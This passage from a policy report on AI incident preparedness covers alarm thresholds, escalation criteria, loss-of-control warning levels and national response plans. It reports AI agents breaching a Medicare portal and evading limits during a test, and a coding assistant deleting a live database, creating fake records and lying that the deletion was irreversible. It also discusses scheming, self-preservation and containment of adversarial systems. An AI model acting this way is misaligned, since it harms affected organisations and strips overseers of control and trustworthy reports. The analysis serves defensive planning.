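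| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Probability of an attack when both sound |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| One tenth | 8% |
| Half | 1.8% |

If half of the false alarms have a common cause, even two alarms together don't reach the 2% threshold. A better second source would be quite different, such as a call from a bank whose balances are wrong.

The error rates can also change. When *CURA* applied its alarm to runs by more advanced AI systems, the false-alarm rate tripled. If that happened to the payment operator, one alarm would raise the probability of an attack to only 0.3%, too low even for the read-only restriction. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends setting tolerances for false alarms and missed events, and recalibrating alert triggers at fixed intervals (such as monthly or quarterly) and after major changes such as a model update.

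The operator can measure its false-alarm rate by counting false alarms for a few months. It has no records from which to estimate the chance of an attack or the share of attacks the alarm would catch. It therefore cannot set exact thresholds, but it can still tell whether its evidence puts the probability of an attack closer to 1% or 50%.

### Criteria for escalating an incident

Governments also need to agree on when one country should involve others. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria, which officials would check in order:

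1. Was AI one of the causes?
2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. Did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) leak out, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? If so, officials assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached the top two of five severity levels?
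6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Officials can escalate the incident for international coordination, alert other countries, or discard it. Any of the events in the third question leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. This idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

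Many existing triggers apply only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, a leak of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues object that a developer may see the leak but not the resulting harm, which occurs outside its systems. They would allow escalation before harm when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified under the third question as a loss of developer control.

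The researchers tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack that used Anthropic's Claude. Harm that builds up gradually was harder to classify. For example, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, but no single image would have been severe enough to escalate.

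Grouping the images led to escalation, but the researchers report that the case did not reach the required severity in any single category on their numerical scale. The result seems to have depended on their judgment, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They tested criteria they designed themselves, so the exercise is more useful for finding gaps than for showing that the criteria work.

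For harm that continues without a clear beginning, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users, the recommended trigger is a change in the level of harm. Similarly, banks already expect some fraud losses every month and escalate when losses exceed an agreed limit.

Gomez and colleagues considered novelty as a criterion but left it out because it is not enough on its own to justify escalation. That makes sense even for plans about unprecedented events, since responders can rarely tell at the start whether an incident is new, and a familiar kind of attack may need an equally fast response.

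### Warning levels for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to watch for signs of attack. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

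- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow instructions.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs by lying or leaving out key facts.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or data beyond set limits.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation.
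- **Drift:** gradually becoming less reliable or less safe during use.

They combine the evidence into five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several real uses, or two or more indicators together |
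| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The scale gives officials and engineers a common vocabulary, but its upper levels are too loosely defined to trigger a plan. In one of the report's examples, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be reversed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link the case to three indicators, and it also involved concealment and measurable harm. If any one condition is enough for level 4, the world reached that level in 2025 because of an incident they call isolated and quickly contained. If all are required, officials still have to decide how many incidents count as "widespread".

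The report takes no position on the current level or on who must do what when the level changes. It warns that by level 4 the systems may already be widely used, so a government using the scale would do better to tie its first actions to level 2 or 3, such as checking that it can still reach its contacts at the developers.

### Signposts for revising the plan

A trigger puts a plan into force, but planners also need to know when the plan is out of date. In an approach called adaptive pathways, they set out a sequence of measures in advance and agree on signposts, which are observable changes that mean the current measures will soon be inadequate. A city might raise its river walls now, reserve land for a storm barrier, and start building the barrier if the sea rises by a set amount. Mengesha and colleagues note that Dutch flood planners already monitor and adapt this way, and they recommend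 that governments revisit AI plans whenever they observe an agreed signpost.

A signpost has to come early enough for planners to finish the next measure. Suppose the payment operator would take 12 months to build a separate emergency network, and will need it once downloadable models can sustain an attack from hijacked machines. If those models are eight months behind the best private ones, an operator that starts building only when a private model can sustain such an attack will finish four months late. It needs an earlier signpost, such as a private model completing half the steps of the attack in a test.

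Work on laws may need to start even earlier. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to act early to keep the option of restraining AI, because clearer signals may arrive too late. This is a reasonable argument for starting slow preparations now, such as drafting a law, but a weaker one for expensive measures that an operator could still put in place after a signpost is reached.

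Choosing a signpost is harder for AI than for floods, since everyone can read a water gauge. Anterola and colleagues suggest tracking the speed of AI progress by establishing the usual trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its highest score for policy updates only to countries with reviews triggered by specific technological advances. But Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action. Scheduled reviews, perhaps every six months, would at least make planners meet if nobody can agree about the signpost.

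### The Australian Medicare portal

A trigger is useless if nobody with the power to act learns that its condition has been met. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the controls on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. It also wrote files onto an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based mainly on Guardian and TechCrunch reports, gives the most detailed timeline.

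| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the activity during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority |
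| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

The Australian government learned of an OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 84 days after it began. For about eight weeks of that time, neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed the breach, so a reporting rule could not have shortened those weeks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the agent (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

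Nearly four more weeks passed between OpenAI's discovery and its email. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and provide a detailed account, but concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The cost-loss rule supports that view, because a short preliminary warning has little downside and even a small chance that the agent had done serious damage would justify sending one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

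The government then took four days to pass the email to its cybersecurity authority and another week to contact OpenAI. An email to a public inbox was a poor way to report a breach, but Services Australia also seems to have had no rule for treating such a message as urgent.

The delay appears to have done little damage, as the portal held aggregate statistics rather than patient records. A trigger that required serious harm would probably not have activated the plan. The OECD's definition of a serious incident, as quoted in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), covers outcomes such as death, serious harm to property and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Unauthorised access to a government system would have been a better trigger, because OpenAI could have recognised it in August without knowing what harm had followed.

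Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory because developers see most of the early evidence of AI incidents but have the least incentive to report it. The Medicare case supports their argument, as does the July attack, which Hugging Face disclosed before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

### Limits on emergency powers

Some triggers would give officials powers they do not normally have. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that many US states define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once a governor declares an emergency, many of these laws let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. A governor could use public alarm about AI to claim these powers before any real emergency and keep them after it ended.

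AI-specific laws can also leave a lot to an official's judgment. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, lets systems that were already in operation keep running for a grace period. According to a translation in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the authority in charge can request that such a system be suspended or terminated if it determines that the system poses "risks of causing serious harm". The authority does not have to wait for an incident, which Gomez and colleagues would probably welcome, but the quoted provision does not specify how likely the harm must be.

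The Cato Institute warns that if emergency triggers are left undefined because nobody can predict what an AI emergency will look like, someone will have to settle the limits in the middle of a crisis. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, which the institute says made the reforms unnecessarily partisan.

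The institute wants governors to rely on objective findings, such as those from a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones.

The outages of November 2026 illustrate the need for independent findings. The US Homeland Security Secretary was 98% certain that they were not cyberattacks. Taken literally, that left a 2% chance of an attack, which is the threshold in the payment operator's example. A numerical trigger offers little protection unless the law also specifies whose estimate counts.

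An independent finding could easily take longer than the two days the July attack lasted, although the institute says its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours. A graded law could address this delay by letting an official with limited evidence order a narrow, reversible measure for 72 hours, such as disconnecting one developer's agents from a payment network. Anything longer or broader might require an independent finding.

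The cost-loss rule also supports requiring stronger evidence for more intrusive powers, if officials count harm to people's freedom and livelihoods as part of the cost. If a shutdown's cost to the public is 10 units rather than 2, the probability needed to justify it rises from 2% to 10%. Two independent alarms would still justify the shutdown, but two alarms that share a tenth of their false alarms would not.

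## Response plans for AI incidents and what strains them

A law can let an official disconnect one developer's agents from a payment network for 72 hours, but someone still has to carry out the order, keep payments going by other means and decide when to reconnect the agents. By the end of 2026, several plans covered parts of this work, some for developers that lose control of their agents, some for organisations those agents break into, and some for governments that have to deal with both.

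### National emergency plans

After the outages of November 2026, Newsweek reported that the US had drawn up plans for a "black"-level cyberattack, the most severe kind. *ΗΠΑ*, Enikos.gr's Greek summary of the article, identifies the plan as the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which the government first published in 2016. The plan is not specific to AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US networks, released a draft update in December 2024.

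The draft grades incidents from level 0 (white), for trivial or unconfirmed incidents, to level 5 (black), for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or human life. Under the draft, according to Newsweek as quoted in Snyder's *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan For A Catastrophic Level 5*, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would coordinate federal operations, the FBI would investigate and counter the threat, CISA would give technical help to affected organisations, and intelligence officials would analyse the threat. If AI agents attacked a payment operator, responders would need all of these, as well as the agents' developer, who is not on that list but may be the only one able to stop the agents.

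China includes AI incidents in its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks to monitor and prevent. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases: preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rebuilding. In September 2025, the national standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor their systems continuously, act quickly in an emergency and assess their response afterwards.

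*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* takes the 2025 list as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. That is plausible, but the same paper finds that China's rules mostly address harmful content and security failures. The emergency system gives officials clear responsibilities and a quick way to mobilise resources, but they still have to work out what to do about, say, agents that keep returning after staff remove them.

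### The ten US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The document's title refers to "super intelligence", a term that an executive order tells US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

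The practices assume an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents exceed their limits without being told to. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe what developers should do at each of five stages:

- Prepare: give agents only the access they need, and expect them to find any gaps. Hold drills, set up a way for outsiders to report problems, and bring in independent auditors.
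- Detect: define in advance what each agent may do, and watch for agents that have gone further.
- Respond: have a policy for shutting agents down, and preserve the model and its surroundings for investigators.
- Recover: before restarting any agent, check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work.
- Report: meet any legal duties, share details of incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

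Some of this advice addresses mistakes that OpenAI made before the July attack, such as resuming tests before its incident response leaders understood the agents' message board. Under the practices, a developer should resume tests only when senior leaders are satisfied that the risk is acceptable. This requirement would have helped only if someone had told those leaders what staff had seen in May and June, so a company also needs a rule about which observations staff must report to senior leaders.

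The shutdown policy should also cover cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, because a broken monitor raises no alarms and staff could easily assume that nothing is wrong.

### Plans for the organisations that agents reach

A developer could follow all ten practices and still leave a victim unprepared. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, says that four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. Mitiga has a commercial interest in victims' defences, but the point is fair because the agencies wrote the practices mainly for developers and say only that they may also apply to organisations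 that deploy such agents.

The payment operator therefore needs its own plan. It could start with CI Fortify, CISA's May 2026 guidance for organisations that run essential services. *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Collins, 2026) gives the guidance's two aims as isolation and recovery. An operator decides which customers and services matter most, identifies the systems they depend on, and prepares to run them while cut off from suppliers, telephone networks and its own business computers. It also keeps records and backups, and regularly practises restoring systems while isolated.

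CISA wrote CI Fortify with hostile states in mind, but says the same preparations help with natural disasters, communications failures and routine breakdowns. That makes them easier to justify than preparations that would help only in an AI attack. If the operator's staff can run payments in isolation for three days, they can do so whether the cause is an AI agent, a flood or a faulty router.

An operator that uses agents itself also needs a list of every agent, with its owner, permissions and underlying model, so that staff know what they would be switching off. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't see how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more of its systems than necessary. The operator also needs a contract that says who must report what, and to whom. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 called for stronger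 contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### Proposals for loss of control

Researchers have gone further than governments in planning for an AI system that people cannot easily stop. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments had no common framework for analysing such incidents, that developers' safety policies differed on how to escalate a risk, and that nobody had set clear thresholds for declaring an emergency. They recommend a shared definition, escalation procedures that developers rehearse, protection for employees who raise concerns, and quick, flexible containment measures. In a second RAND report that year, Boudreaux and colleagues outlined the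 institutions that governments would need before they could respond.

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University proposes a more detailed scheme in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He first separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He then divides the first group into adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which control is lost because systems interact too fast or people depend on them too much. Each kind has four scenarios, which vary by how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure and by either how capable it is or how fast events move.

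| | Shallowly embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, more capable | A system has just escaped and still depends on computers that people can identify | A powerful system resists control and has prepared for attempts to contain it |
| Adversarial, less capable | A system resists shutdown but is easy to contain | Many simple agents have spread across ordinary devices |
| Accidental, faster | A chain reaction between AI systems, like a sudden market crash | Systems in several sectors reinforce one another's behaviour |
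| Accidental, slower | Oversight weakens, but people can easily restore it | Institutions come to depend on AI and lose the skills to manage without it |

The hijacked-machine scenario from earlier sections belongs mostly with the simple agents on ordinary devices. The July attack is harder to place because the agents deliberately evaded their limits, but apparently to pass a test, not to take control from people.

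Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes by how much infrastructure responders have to restrict. In class 0, they disrupt no more than a single data centre. In class 1, they restrict networks or groups of data centres. In class 2, they shut down essential infrastructure such as electricity, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse.

Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends drafting international agreements on AI before a crisis, with the main obligations fixed in advance and other parts that governments can swap to suit the crisis. Its model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an international agreement to phase down chemicals called hydrofluorocarbons. A full US-led draft of the amendment had existed for years, so negotiators could move quickly once governments were willing.

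The negotiators of the Kigali Amendment knew which chemicals they wanted to restrict, but people drafting an AI agreement in advance would not know whether the crisis would involve a biological weapon, a bank or an escaped model. Drafts are therefore likely to be most useful for matters that arise in every case, such as whom each government calls, what evidence it shares and how quickly. Chatham House acknowledges that governments would still need the political will to use the drafts when a crisis came.

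| Plan | Incident it assumes | How it grades incidents |
|---|---|---|
| US cyber plan | A cyber incident, not specific to AI | Six levels of severity |
| Ten US practices | A developer's agent exceeds its limits during training or testing | Severity scores |
| Chinese guidelines | Ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models | Four levels of severity |
| Gruetzemacher's framework | A catastrophic loss of control | Three classes, by the restrictions needed |
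| Chatham House's proposals | An AI crisis that crosses borders | "Red lines" that governments agree in advance |

These grades help responders decide how to treat an incident that has begun. None of them measures likelihood, so a finance ministry can't use them to decide how much to spend beforehand.

Ignoring probability can also delay a response. Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of containment becomes justified when an incident's damage exceeds roughly the damage that the containment would do. Suppose that restricting a country's networks would do 100 units of damage, and that an incident has done 10 units but has a 30% chance of doing another 1,000. Officials who took his rule literally would wait. Under the cost-loss rule they should act, because the restriction would avoid an expected 300 units of damage while doing only 100.

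Writers on response plans give six reasons why these plans might fail in an AI incident. Each reason also applies to other hazards to some degree, so planners can borrow methods from planning for those hazards.

### Events that outrun human decisions

Participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST plans to revise its main incident response guide and may add a separate part on harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction.

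The incidents of 2026 only partly support that warning. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, which is little time for a government to respond but enough for on-call engineers. Much longer delays came from failures to notice incidents, and faster decisions would not have shortened them. According to TechRadar, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia on 18 July went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

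Engineers already use automatic cut-offs for hazards that move too fast for people to respond. US stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply, power grids disconnect equipment when the frequency becomes unstable, and reactors shut themselves down. Gruetzemacher proposes similar circuit breakers for accidental AI incidents, at the level of a single site, a country or several countries. If a breaker fails, it should leave the AI disconnected.

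Automatic measures have to cause little disruption because many alarms are false. In the earlier example, the payment operator gets about 3.7 false alarms a year and a real attack about once in 27 years. Suppose an attack does 20 units of damage in the 40 minutes the duty manager takes to decide. Automatically stopping the agents from changing records would prevent an average of about 0.7 units of loss a year and, at 0.1 units per alarm, cause about 0.4. Automatically disconnecting the agents for a day would still cause more loss than it could prevent. The operator should automate the restriction and leave the disconnection to the manager.

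For the same reason, Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for class 2. He wants such a shutdown to require extremely strong evidence and approval from the highest political authority, but concedes that the evidence may not arrive quickly. He suggests that a default rule may be needed for when nobody can reach the people in charge. Such a rule would be dangerous for electricity, because an ordinary telephone failure could lead an engineer to believe that the government had stopped responding. It would be safer to name several deputies in advance and set up more than one way to reach each of them.

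### Systems that react to containment

Experiments have shown AI systems deceiving their overseers and resisting shutdown. In July, OpenAI's agents also worked around limits the company had set beforehand. The July incident is weaker evidence about how agents would behave once people started trying to remove them, because the attack subsided when many of the agents' runs ended.

Human hackers routinely react to containment, so security teams know not to assume that an intruder has gone just because the alarms have stopped. Gruetzemacher applies the same caution to AI. Containment stops an AI system from doing more harm, but the system may only be dormant or confined. He therefore adds a separate step, threat neutralisation, in which responders eliminate the threat before they lift any restrictions, because the system could otherwise start doing harm again.

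Gruetzemacher's scheme requires responders to know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental incident, they can reset a circuit breaker soon after breaking the connection that caused the problem. In an adversarial one, they tighten restrictions step by step and keep each one until they have checked that it is safe to relax. He acknowledges that his framework does not cover how to tell the two apart, and nobody could have been sure which kind they faced in the first hours of an incident like July's.

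A cautious plan would let a breaker trip automatically but require a person to reset it, after checks like those the US agencies recommend. If responders mistake an accident for adversarial behavior, the service stays down longer than necessary. The opposite mistake is much more serious, because they may reconnect an adversarial system.

Responders also need to know what to contain. ExecutiveGov reports that isolating one computer may not stop an agent, because it can hold accounts on many connected services. The payment operator's plan should therefore list who can cancel each agent's permissions, including permissions that outside companies control, and how to reach those people at night.

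### Networks that responders need

In November 2026, the NSA's internal classified network went offline, and the agency staggered arrival times for some staff at its headquarters. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed urgent software updates, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, and some systems did not restart properly after staff installed the fixes. The NSA itself described a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance and said its critical work had continued.

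The outage shows how an emergency can disable the organisations meant to deal with it, even though nobody attacked the NSA in that case. The NSA had helped issue the warning about PHP in October, and it is one of the two agencies to which developers should report incidents under the ten practices. A developer therefore needs a second way to reach it.

Storms and earthquakes cause the same problem when they bring down telephone lines. In 2018, a US government advisory council warned that a catastrophic power cut could disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and health care at the same time. According to Enikos.gr's summary of CISA's 2022 guidance, the first two days after a cyberattack may bring confusion, communication failures and lost digital evidence, and a long response can exhaust staff.

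AI incidents differ in that responders may have to shut down networks deliberately. A government that orders a class 1 network shutdown could lose the ability to send further orders or learn whether anyone obeyed the first. Officials would need to distribute instructions beforehand, including when to restore service, and keep some radios or private lines that do not depend on those networks.

A shutdown would also interrupt the supply of food and medicine, and Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shortages. He recommends protecting these supplies and adding spare capacity to power systems. He argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know people can survive it. These preparations also lower C in the cost-loss rule, which would justify acting on weaker evidence.

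### Knowledge and access that developers hold

During the July attack, Hugging Face could see an intruder but did not know whose it was. OpenAI, which could end the agents' runs, did not know where the agents had gone. Chatham House describes a general problem in which private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, and governments can't coordinate a response to threats they can't see.

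Officials at Three Mile Island similarly had to rely on readings from inside the plant, and they misunderstood some of them. But a nuclear regulator knows which company runs each reactor. AI agents can turn up on the computers of an organisation that has never dealt with their developer, so the victim's plan needs a way to identify the developer. A public list of emergency contacts, which each developer promised to answer at any hour, would be an easy first step. It would also help developers contact affected organisations, since OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to a public inbox.

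Several laws and codes now require developers to share some of what they know, although the triggers and deadlines vary:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

Reports on these timescales can help officials warn other organisations and investigate the cause, but they would often come too late to stop a two-day attack. Chatham House therefore recommends emergency channels between companies and governments, and legal powers for officials to demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to court scrutiny. It also wants government AI safety institutes to have a formal role in crisis response, because they already work with the leading developers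 and have some access to their models. An institute with a few staff on call could help officials question a developer's account during the incident.

What developers know about an incident will be harder to reconstruct later. Investigators may be unable to reproduce what an AI system did, because it may respond differently when they repeat the same conditions. Developers therefore have good reason to preserve evidence, as the US practices recommend. TechRadar's article similarly advises victims to keep their own logs where agents can't alter them, and to keep them long enough to cover delays like the 84 days before Australia learned of the Medicare breach.

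Response plans work less well when agents run on a model that anyone can download. Somani and colleagues point out that people can use and modify such models with little oversight. The developer may understand the model better than anyone else but have no way to switch off the copies, so responders have to rely on the companies that run the computers and networks the copies use. Those companies may be in several countries, and a plan that names only the leading AI developers will omit them.

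### Models that change faster than plans

The US government first published its cyber plan in 2016 and took about eight years to produce a draft update, which Newsweek still described as a draft in November 2026. China's guidelines for generative AI took nine months to go from draft to final version. The ten US practices came out five months after NIST's workshop, but in the same year the number of known break-ins by agents acting without instructions rose from none to several.

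AI planners can separate the parts of a response plan that last from the parts that soon go out of date. The rule about who may order a shutdown can last for years, while the description of what agents can do, and of which measures still contain them, belongs in an annex that a small team can revise every few months. Influenza vaccination works in a similar way. Manufacturers have to update the vaccine regularly because the virus changes so quickly, but the clinics, nurses and delivery routes stay much the same.

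Chatham House's interchangeable drafts would allow something similar between countries. The EU's Code of Practice encourages planners to look further ahead. Developers are supposed to define risk levels by what their models can do, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might pass the highest one. If a developer expects to reach that level in nine months and a government needs a year to prepare, officials know they are already late. But the estimates come from developers, who may not want to announce that a dangerous model is close.

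Revising a plan frequently also creates problems. Staff may mistakenly follow an earlier version they trained on, and each change can contradict another organisation's plan. This is another reason to put frequent changes in the annex and rarely alter the core.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

Planners for floods and earthquakes accept that deaths can't be reversed and concentrate on saving everyone else, since rescuers and a working government will still exist afterwards. In the gravest AI scenarios, people might lose the ability to respond at all. Nothing like that happened in 2026, and the belief that it could happen rests on arguments about more capable systems.

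Some people argue that effort should go into prevention, because a response plan is useless by definition if nobody can regain control. Gruetzemacher agrees that "impossible" scenarios need no plan for response or recovery, and says that little work on managing incidents exists because many people assume incidents are unmanageable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also favours prevention, and compares its proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

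Gruetzemacher replies that people can change which scenarios are impossible. If engineers can shut down a power station only through its software, an AI system that took over the software could lock them out. If they install a switch that works only by hand, they can still cut the power. Like prevention, this work has to be done before an incident, but its purpose is to keep a response possible. He proposes that experts list the conditions under which people could always regain control, then protect those conditions one by one. He admits that the list would need constant work and that it is unclear which organisation could manage it.

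Responders also can't know at the start whether an incident is recoverable. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, a capable system escapes but for a brief period still depends on computers that people can find. A government that had made no plans because it expected escapes to be hopeless would waste that period deciding who was in charge.

The disagreement is about how often such a period would exist. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a dangerous system escapes in a given year, and half of all escapes become irreversible. The yearly chance of an irreversible loss is then 0.5%. Preventive measures that made escapes a fifth less likely would reduce it to 0.4%, and so would a response plan that stopped a fifth of the escapes that would otherwise become irreversible. But if every escape were irreversible whatever anyone did, the response plan would achieve nothing, and all the money should go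 to prevention.

In July, OpenAI could still stop its agents' runs, so a response plan is clearly worth having for systems like those. With far more capable systems, responders might have only hours, or no time at all. Large sums would then be better spent on prevention than on, for example, a stockpile of computers that nobody may get the chance to use. In either case, a government should keep the cheaper response measures, such as contact lists, named deputies and backup lines of communication, because it will need them for the lesser incidents that are already happening.

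## Testing plans before the event

Planners can test a contact list by calling the numbers at night. A plan for stopping AI agents that keep coming back is harder to test, because nobody has faced such an event and staging it in full would be reckless. Planners can still test some of the assumptions the plan depends on, as long as they know which ones they are testing.

### Three tests

An execution test checks whether people can carry out a plan. One night, the payment operator might time how long its duty manager takes to cancel every agent's permissions.

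A fit test checks whether the plan would limit the harm in the scenario it was written for. A manager may cancel the AI agents' permissions in ten minutes, but that achieves little if the agents have already copied the passwords to other accounts. The operator could test this by hiring hackers to act out the scenario on an isolated copy of its network.

A transfer test checks whether the plan helps in a scenario its writers did not have in mind. This matters most for unprecedented incidents, because the real one will probably differ from every scenario in the plan.

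A plan can pass one test and fail another, as in Rikuzen-Takada in 2011, where some residents reached their designated shelter and died there.

### Leaving one scenario out

Planners can't test a plan against an event that nobody has imagined, but they can approximate this test by setting aside one of their own scenarios. They list the preparations that the remaining scenarios call for, then check how many of the needs in the omitted scenario those preparations would meet. Statisticians test models in a similar way, by fitting them to some of the data and checking them against the rest.

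The payment operator's three scenarios give these results:

| Scenario left out | Needs that the other two scenarios cover | Need that they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted records | Offline copy | Someone with authority to switch the agent off |
| Break-in from outside | Offline copy, clean machines | A contact at the agents' developer |
| Agents on hijacked machines | Offline copy, clean machines | Internet providers willing to cut the machines off |

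The lists cover five of the eight needs, but that count makes the plan look better than it is. The measures that carry over help the operator recover, but each time the lists lack a way to stop the agents. The operator could look for one that works no matter who runs the agents, such as disconnecting its payment network from the outside world.

The ratings by Mengesha and colleagues would allow the same test on a larger scale. For example, a list made without the scenarios that threatened human survival would lack all four containment capabilities and cover at most nine of the 12 capabilities that the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios require. Variation in the pilot was about as large within each class of threat as between classes, so hiding a single cyber scenario can be a real test even if the other cyber scenarios stay in the set.

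### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND ran the same AI crisis exercise with four groups over two months starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which took two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

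Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One group had only officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Participants had to advise the president on whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent further attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

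The participants found that they could not do several things they considered essential:

- **Identify the attacker quickly.** If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not do both.
- **Shut down only the dangerous machines.** They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could organise a shutdown with the companies that made and ran them.
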